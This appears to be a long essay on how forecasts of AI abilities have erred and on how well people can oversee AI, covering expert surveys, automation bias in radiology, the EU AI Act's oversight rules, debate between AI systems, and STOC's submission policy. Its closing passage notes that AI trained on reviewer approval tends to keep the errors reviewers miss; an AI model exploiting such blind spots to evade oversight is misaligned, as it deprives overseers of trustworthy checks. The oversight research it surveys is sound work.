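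Suppose a program judges 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones correctly, while a person judges 80% of the routine cases and 75% of the unusual ones correctly. If a fifth of all cases are unusual, the program is right 88% of the time and the person 79%. If the program handles the routine cases and the person handles the unusual ones, together they are right 91% of the time, even though she is less accurate overall. This works only if somebody can identify the unusual cases in advance, and only until the program also gets 75% of them right.

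## What errors recur in forecasts of what machines will not do?

Dividing work between a person and a machine requires guessing how long the machine will stay worse at the person's share. People have made such guesses since the 1950s, but writers mostly quote the ones that now look foolish. Collections of forecasts that were not chosen to make a point are a better guide to which mistakes are common.

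### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled it by searching the online literature. They found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

The predicted dates for human-level AI looked little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years, and they didn't converge over the decades. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the same pattern appeared among predictions that had already failed. A forecaster who answered "in about twenty years" in both 1960 and 2010 would be taking little account of what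 happened in between.

The collection includes only published forecasts, and people who publish a date may think differently from colleagues who don't. It is also better evidence of disagreement than of error, because many of the forecast dates had not yet passed.

Armstrong and colleagues expected dates like these to be poor, since forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback. They also distinguish goals that take only "grind", meaning hard work that is confidently expected to succeed, from goals that take new ideas. Managers can often estimate grind quite well. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. It was a good example, since the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 surprised forecasters.

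### What AI researchers expected

A survey can also reach people who would never publish a predicted date. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to the project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The survey's forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

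| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Met, roughly on time |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2027 | Open |
| Do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2053 | Open |
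| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met about 24 years early |
| The same | 2024 | About 2054 | Met about 28 years early |

The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), did well on language. Its respondents gave 20 of 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. Researchers' expectations for particular tasks have since moved in both directions. The 296 researchers in a 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Later respondents seem to have thought that many of the first survey's dates were too early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that by 2022 and 2023 researchers expected 15 of them later than the 2016 respondents had.

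Expectations about AI as a whole barely moved for years and then moved suddenly. In 2016, the AI field gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Six years later, the date was 2060. By October 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was 2047. A 13-year change in little more than a year suggests that most of the field hadn't seen the improvement coming, though it was reasonable to change one's mind after seeing better models.

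The worst miss was in mathematics. In 2023, respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals and 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, VentureBeat reported. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the December 2024 median forecast for solving such a problem at about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that forecast.

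The 2023 question required a machine to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". People apparently contributed little to the argument that settled the invariant subspace problem. The agents built on a method that two mathematicians had published, which one could count as human input, but mathematicians also build on each other's methods.

Other forecasters were closer, but still late. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasts was December 2035, though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which could take years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) required only that AI solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it. Its median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, but only 10% by 2027. One surprise doesn't discredit a 10% forecast, since one in ten of them should come true,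 but repeated surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a flaw in the forecasting.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

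| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody knows why the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations are so far apart. Respondents who were asked about occupations began by considering four specific jobs and then had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Dwelling on a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Only respondents who were asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without serious disruption.

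A subtler change in wording also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. The others estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% or 90%. Both questions describe the same probability curve, so consistent people would give matching answers. In 2023, answers to the first wording put an even chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, and answers to the second put it 17 years away. AI Impacts averages the two, which gives a single date but doesn't show which wording produces the more accurate forecast.

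Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

The date for mathematics is therefore less precise than it looks, but wording is unlikely to explain the whole error. If a different wording had halved the wait researchers expected in December 2024, the date would have been about 2039, still 13 years late.

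AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) carefully separated performance claims from authority claims. It told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Without this instruction, someone who expected the law to require human jurors forever might have answered "never", however capable they thought machines would become.

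### Forecasts since 2024

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

His own forecasts are a good example. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. That was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, models had scored 53% a year before the date for which he had predicted 23%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count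 it had already reached $100 billion in July. (Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.)

Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 12% two years later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but the forecast will be much too low long before then.

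These misses are less independent than they look, because almost all of the questions depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who underestimated that in early 2025 was likely to be wrong about several questions at once, but would have looked like a good forecaster if progress had slowed.

Another group did much better. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

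| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
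| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for hacking was far off. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting point. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting point, the growth many respondents assumed would have produced no more than $19.2 billion.

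Most of these respondents had worked or studied in AI, but usually for no more than five years, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. They may have done well partly because they expected fast progress and it came, but respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as the rest. The respondents also had an easier task than anyone predicting when a Millennium problem would be solved. They were forecasting a year ahead from a current score, and OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was still open.

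David Levy's graph of chess ratings, which did much better than his own later guess, had a similar advantage.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory have more often erred by predicting too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the forecasts that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

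Five predictions chosen because they were loud can't establish much. They also don't contradict Todd's kinder verdict on company leaders, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the website but as nearly right in his account. The better way to score a forecast depends on its use. A year's delay hardly matters to a government preparing for a new technology, but it matters a great deal to an investor who has borrowed money.

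Employment has changed much less than AI's abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, and they were right. Some respondents in Epoch AI's review expected public concern to jump in 2025 because of job losses, but it didn't.

Physical work has also been slow to change. In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers predicted later dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople than they had in 2016, but an earlier date for their own. Machines still could not fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee in 2023, though respondents gave them at least an even chance of doing so within ten years. Carmakers who promised driverless fleets by about 2020 made the most expensive overestimate of progress in physical work.

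### Mistakes behind the claims that failed

Many people who said that machines would never do something were describing the machines they knew. Bar-Hillel ruled out every "imaginable" program for choosing the right meaning of "pen", although he had considered only programs that relied on hand-written knowledge. His claim would have survived if he had limited it to those programs, because a claim about a method is much easier to defend than a claim about machines.

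Others assumed that what people find hard must be hard for machines. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that the opposite is often true, which is now called *Moravec's paradox*. It was fairly easy to make a computer do well at checkers or on an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec argued that evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things without noticing how much they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels difficult because we aren't very good at it.

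The forecasts about mathematics fit this pattern. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Few people can do research in mathematics, so it looked like one of the last things a machine would learn. But a computer can check each step of a formal proof, and there is no comparable check for a novel. A program can therefore make millions of attempts at a proof and immediately identify the ones that worked.

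Moravec's paradox is only a rough guide, though. Go is hard for people, yet machines took 19 years longer to master it than chess. Machines also learned to recognise a friend's face, which people find easy, once engineers had enough labelled photographs. Forecasters would probably do better to ask whether plenty of recorded examples exist and whether a program can get quick feedback on its errors than to ask how difficult the task feels.

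A third mistake was to assume that a machine must work as a person does. Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, because he believed that people used theirs to play it. Deep Blue did not need general intelligence to win. Observing how an expert does a job shows us one way to do it, and we usually don't know how many others there are.

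Forecasts can also compare a machine with the wrong alternative. In MYCIN's blinded test, the judges rejected about a third of its prescriptions but even more of the specialists'. People who compare a program with an ideal doctor will reject one that is better than the doctor they would actually see. Too weak an alternative can make a machine look better than it is, as when researchers compare a therapy chatbot with a waiting list. The fairest comparison is with what would happen without the machine, when some patients would see a specialist and others would get no care.

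### Changing the test afterwards

When a machine succeeds at a task, people often decide that the task never took intelligence. In her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. Dreyfus responded this way to the programs that imitated investment bankers.

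But it is sometimes right to change the test. After Deep Blue won, Hofstadter could have concluded either that the machine had general intelligence or that chess was a poor test of it. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win showed that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence, and Hofstadter was right to give up on the test.

One sign that a critic is learning rather than making excuses is that he raised his doubt before a machine passed the test. Years before any program solved the Winograd schemas, Hofstadter warned that engineers would find tricks for them, so nobody could accuse him of inventing the objection to avoid defeat. A critic should also apply the new standard to people. Anyone who says that passing a law exam proves nothing about a program's legal ability ought to explain why we accept it as evidence of a student's. A critic who drops one test should be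 able to name another and say what result would change his mind. Levy did so when he made his bet, but Dreyfus never said how much progress in chess would have been enough.

Enthusiasts also change the standard for judging their predictions. Simon called his 1957 predictions highly successful, although the computer chess champion he predicted arrived 30 years late. Hinton later said that his remark about radiologists had concerned only reading images, which is much narrower than the advice he had given.

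### Why enthusiasts are overconfident

The founders of AI were the people best qualified to judge how hard it would be, and they were far too optimistic. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, and think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so it seemed natural that they would soon manage ordinary language too.

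The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell analysed this kind of overconfidence in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, and traced it to four assumptions:

- Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus had mocked this with his brother Stuart's comparison to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon.
- What is easy for people will be easy for machines, and what is hard for people will be hard for machines.
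- A program does what its name suggests. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", they are tempted to think that a program that does well on it comprehends what it reads.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so engineers can reproduce it without a body.

The second assumption leads forecasters to overestimate machines at some tasks and underestimate them at others. Most adults can drive but can't do mathematical research, so driving looked easier to automate. Someone who held this assumption in 2016 would have expected driverless cars too soon and machine-made proofs later than they came.

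Mitchell's other warnings have had mixed results since 2021. Models trained mainly to predict the next word of a text, which sounds like a very narrow task, have turned out to be useful for a wide range of work, even though they have no bodies. Her fourth point holds up better for robots, which still struggle with jobs that need hands. Mitchell gave no dates, so her paper can't be wrong about timing, as Simon's forecast was. It explains why people are overconfident but offers little help in deciding when to believe them. Since 2025, the more common error, at least about what models can do, has been to expect too little.

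### What the surviving claims rest on

Some claims that people would keep a decision have lasted. The table compares several of them with claims that failed.

| Claim | Reason behind it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians predict better than formulas | A formula can't see the whole person | Failed |
| No program will resolve ambiguous words | It would need endless knowledge of the world | Failed |
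| No computer will beat the chess champion | Chess needs human intuition | Failed |
| Machines won't make major mathematical discoveries | Discovery needs human insight | Failed |
| Some bail judges can improve on an algorithm | They know things that it doesn't | Held for about one judge in ten |
| Scientists will choose the research questions | Choosing well takes judgment | Held, but nobody has tested it properly |
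| Radiologists will still be needed | Software can't replace a doctor's reading | Held, largely for other reasons |
| People will judge criminal cases | Defendants are owed a human decision | Held |

Most of the claims that failed were that machines could not do the thinking a decision requires. The claims that have lasted so far depend more on what information the machine receives, what it can physically do, and what other people will accept. This pattern is drawn from well-known cases in hindsight, so it needs testing on claims recorded before the outcome is known.

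*Missing information* protects a person's role only until someone records it. If courts recorded what the better bail judges noticed about defendants, a program could use it too. The role of a doctor who examines patients is more secure, because somebody has to collect the facts before they can be recorded.

*Scarce feedback* makes it difficult to train a machine, but people need feedback just as much. Shanteau's list of experts who perform badly is full of people who seldom learn whether they were right. When nobody finds out for years whether a research question was worth asking, the claim that scientists choose questions well can go unrefuted even if it is false.

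The rule that machines will not do physical work has been more accurate than most. It would have been wrong about city driving, though, where recordings of real traffic gave engineers plenty of examples. Engineers have fewer useful recordings of work that varies from one house or patient to the next.

Liability can keep a person in a job that a machine does better. Insurers' caution about automated diagnosis helps protect American radiologists, as do payment rules. A forecaster who considered only accuracy would have missed both. This protection can disappear quickly if a legislature changes the rules, even if the software stays the same.

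*A preference for people* is hardest to overcome with better machines, because it doesn't depend on how well they perform. Americans in the Harvard survey still wanted human clergy and childcare workers even if an AI could do the work better and for less money. But preferences also change, as they did at Wimbledon, where few people now want the line judges back.

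## Where will people remain able to oversee AI?

A law or a preference can keep a person involved in a decision long after a machine has become better at making it. The person's job is then usually *human oversight*, which means checking the machine's decisions with the power to correct or stop them, but someone can have this job without being good at it.

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, know the better answer, and have the time and power to act. Suppose a bank employee checks the loan applications that a program refuses. If the program has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, she may not notice. If something looks wrong, she may still not know whether the applicant should get the loan. And if she has two minutes per file and needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal, she will probably let the refusal stand.

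Small errors are especially easy to miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately put errors into some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so noticing a disagreement did not necessarily lead them to act on it.

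### What the rules assume

As amended, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose whom to hire, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should lead them to reject it. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

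None of this applies yet, because the EU has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. One reason is that standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so companies still have no agreed test of effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias may be especially hard to enforce, because a company can warn a reviewer about the bias, but nobody can easily prove afterwards that she kept the warning in mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of naming the bias in the Act in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

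Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. He examined 41 laws, bills and other official documents. Some restrict decisions that a program makes alone, but an agency can get around this by having a clerk sign them. Others rely on officials to overrule the program, which most studies find they do badly. Still others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it, and often call for the overseer to see an explanation of the program's output. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

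Green also thinks these rules do harm. Officials feel safe adopting a faulty program because somebody will check it, and when it fails, the employee who checked it gets blamed instead of the officials who chose it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the program.

Some later experiments are more encouraging. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often if it helped them weigh the options than if it gave a conventional recommendation with an explanation. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports on 280 runs of AI-assisted social science research and concludes that human checkpoints make such research reliable. The researchers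 counted it as a success each time a person found a flaw in a study's design and refused to approve it. About one in ten of the bail judges also did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Green is right that a rule can't give people the ability to oversee a program, but some people have that ability, and better design can strengthen it.

Catching a machine's mistakes is only half of the job, though. A reviewer also has to leave its right answers alone.

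### When does a reviewer help?

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a machine's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers. If the machine errs in 10 of every 100 cases, she corrects 6 errors and overturns 4.5 right answers, so her review removes a net 1.5 errors. If engineers then reduce the machine's error rate to 2%, she corrects 1.2 errors and overturns 4.9 right answers, so her review adds a net 3.7 errors. Her review now makes the results worse, though she is as good at it as before, because the machine leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn.

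Some errors are worse than others. A doctor who overlooks a cancer usually does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary test. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer, review does more good than harm at both error rates. The table gives results per 100 cases, and the last column counts each corrected error as ten.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain, equal costs | Net gain, missed error costs ten times as much |
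|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 | +55.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 4.75 | −1.75 | +25.25 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 4.9 | −3.7 | +7.1 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 4.98 | −4.7 | −2.0 |

In general, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, s the share of its right answers that she spoils, and k the cost of a missed error relative to a spoiled answer. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review pays only if

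e > s / (kc + s)

For this reviewer, the threshold is 7.7% when the costs are equal and 0.8% when a missed error costs ten times as much. If the machine's error rate started at 10% and halved every year, she would stop being useful after about four and a half months in the first case and three and a half years in the second.

An employer can extend this by sending her only the doubtful cases. Suppose a machine with a 2% error rate marks 10 of every 100 cases as uncertain, and these contain 1.5 of its 2 errors. Reviewing only those 10, she corrects 0.9 errors and makes about 0.4 right answers wrong, so she helps again even when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. This depends on the machine marking the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

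### Reviewers who follow the machine

Real reviewers often do worse than the numbers in that example. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, on a standard scale, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so anyone who accepted all 40 would have been right 70% of the time. The last column applies the same 70/30 mix of right and wrong suggestions to each group's results.

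| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, and only slightly. If all mistakes are equally bad, they would improve on a system only if it erred in more than about 28% of cases. The test was harsher than clinical practice would be, because the suggestions were fake and wrong unusually often, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

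*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, found that the AI's false detections influenced inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

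Software can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the AI's output. The same review covers a trial of 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The training therefore didn't fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had done it.

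People may be no better at resisting bad advice from other people than from AI. In another experiment the review describes, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Relying on a machine might also make a reviewer worse at the task. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced software that marks possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

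Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study was observational, that the two groups of patients differed, and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference makes the decline harder to explain away. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

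A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the software, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they were no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

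Both studies could be right. The Polish one counted adenomas of any size, so its doctors might have lost some ability to find small growths that the Norwegian measure left out. They also still had the software for other examinations, and may have concentrated less without it because they were used to its help. Reduced concentration would be bad for patients but easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

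### Can AI help people judge AI?

A reviewer who can't find an error alone might recognize it if a second AI system pointed it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped the judge would see through a bad argument more easily when a capable opponent was attacking it.

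Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people judge claims about obscure scientific and technological subjects, such as whether supersonic aircraft had an established market in the 1970s. People chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. When a single system argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. A weighted vote among several judges did better than individual judges, at 65.3%.

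Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one model answered programming and logic problems, a second criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged them. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage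 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as they had without criticism. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique would have worked about as well with less computation.

These judges were AI systems working on problems whose answers a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that AI critiques of summaries and code can also help people, though the critics sometimes invent faults. They also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

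People may welcome this kind of help before anyone knows how accurate it is. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, an AI system reviewed papers alongside human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a survey with 5,834 responses preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. However, the survey measured how accurate the reviews seemed, and an overseer can misjudge accuracy.

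### Correct but not understood

A proof checker can settle whether a result is correct without helping anyone understand it. When the checker Lean accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians still couldn't say why the theorem was true. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now has a similar problem with ordinary papers.

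STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. These people probably couldn't answer questions about their own results. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for the 2027 conference, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list now has 1,665.

STOC's *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions. Authors must be human and are fully responsible for what they submit, though they may use AI if they disclose it. One author must explain the paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

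The video the committee requires is meant to show that at least one person understands the proofs, which a proof checker can't test because it only checks whether they are correct. The video is imperfect evidence, since an author can rehearse an explanation that AI helped to prepare, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

### A forecasting procedure

The evidence on reviewers and the longer record of human and machine judgment suggest five questions for forecasting how long people will be able to oversee a task:

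- *Is checking easier than doing?* Anyone can tell whether a key opens a lock, including people who couldn't cut the key. Where checking is that much easier, a person can oversee a machine far more capable than she is.
- *Does feedback arrive?* Without it, a reviewer can't learn which of her corrections were right, and her intuition is unlikely to become reliable.
- *Does the person know something the machine lacks?* This has to be something that bears on the decision and that nobody has recorded in a form the machine can use.
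- *Are their errors independent?* A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the machine will miss most of the machine's, for the same reason that a forecaster adds little to a program that shares her errors.
- *How fast is the machine improving?* Researchers can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer corrects and how many right answers she spoils. They can then estimate when the machine's error rate will fall below the threshold at which review pays.

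The table applies them to four tasks.

| | Formal proof | Routine scan | AI agent's code change | Choice of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is checking easier? | Yes, a program does it | Only for the spots that software marks | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | No |
| Does feedback arrive? | At once | Often months or years later | Soon for crashes, late for security holes | Slowly, and people dispute it |
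| What might the person know? | Which theorem she meant | The patient's symptoms and history | What the users need | What she wants |
| Are errors independent? | Mostly, as checker and prover work differently | Often not, as both judge the same image | Less so if AI also wrote the tests | There is no agreed list of errors |
| How fast is the machine improving? | Very fast | Steadily | Fast | Hard to measure |

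People should remain able to verify formal proofs however good machines get at finding them, because checking a proof takes less skill than finding one. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a machine could flawlessly prove a theorem that differs from the intended one by a single misplaced condition. A person can usually check the statement even if the proof runs to millions of lines, unless the definitions in the statement become too complicated to follow.

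Having a person double-check routine scans will probably be among the first kinds of oversight to stop being worthwhile. Confirming that a scan is clear takes about as much work as reading it from scratch, and the radiologist and the software may overlook the same faint shadow. But people can still oversee the software by tracking its results across many patients. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the example of a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor seeing one alert at a time could hardly have worked out how badly it performed, but researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

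How well people will be able to oversee an agent's code changes depends on the size of the changes. A programmer can read a ten-line change and run the tests, but she can't read a hundred thousand lines carefully before the next change arrives. With changes that large, she will oversee the agent by deciding what the tests must cover and which systems it may touch. That works for faults she can anticipate, but it is harder to tell whether the agent kept to its instructions along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic methods of judging this in simulated agent tasks. The methods agreed with human labels in 60–67% of cases, no better than a rule that called every case compliant. The people who supplied the labels also found the judgment difficult.

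Choosing a goal is different, because a person's claim to decide rests partly on authority and doesn't depend on deciding better than a machine. A city council is entitled to choose between a park and a car park even if a machine could predict more accurately which one residents would like. But the council can lose effective control if it can't foresee the results of its choice, or if the machine selects the options and arguments that council members see. Council members may therefore keep the right to choose goals indefinitely, but to choose well they will increasingly depend on advice they can't check themselves.

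### Is oversight too different from past tasks?

Most of the evidence behind these questions comes from tasks such as reading scans, forecasting rain and setting bail, where the machine isn't trained to win its reviewers' approval and so hasn't been shaped by what they overlook. But developers may train an AI system on its reviewers' approval, and the errors that survive such training will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

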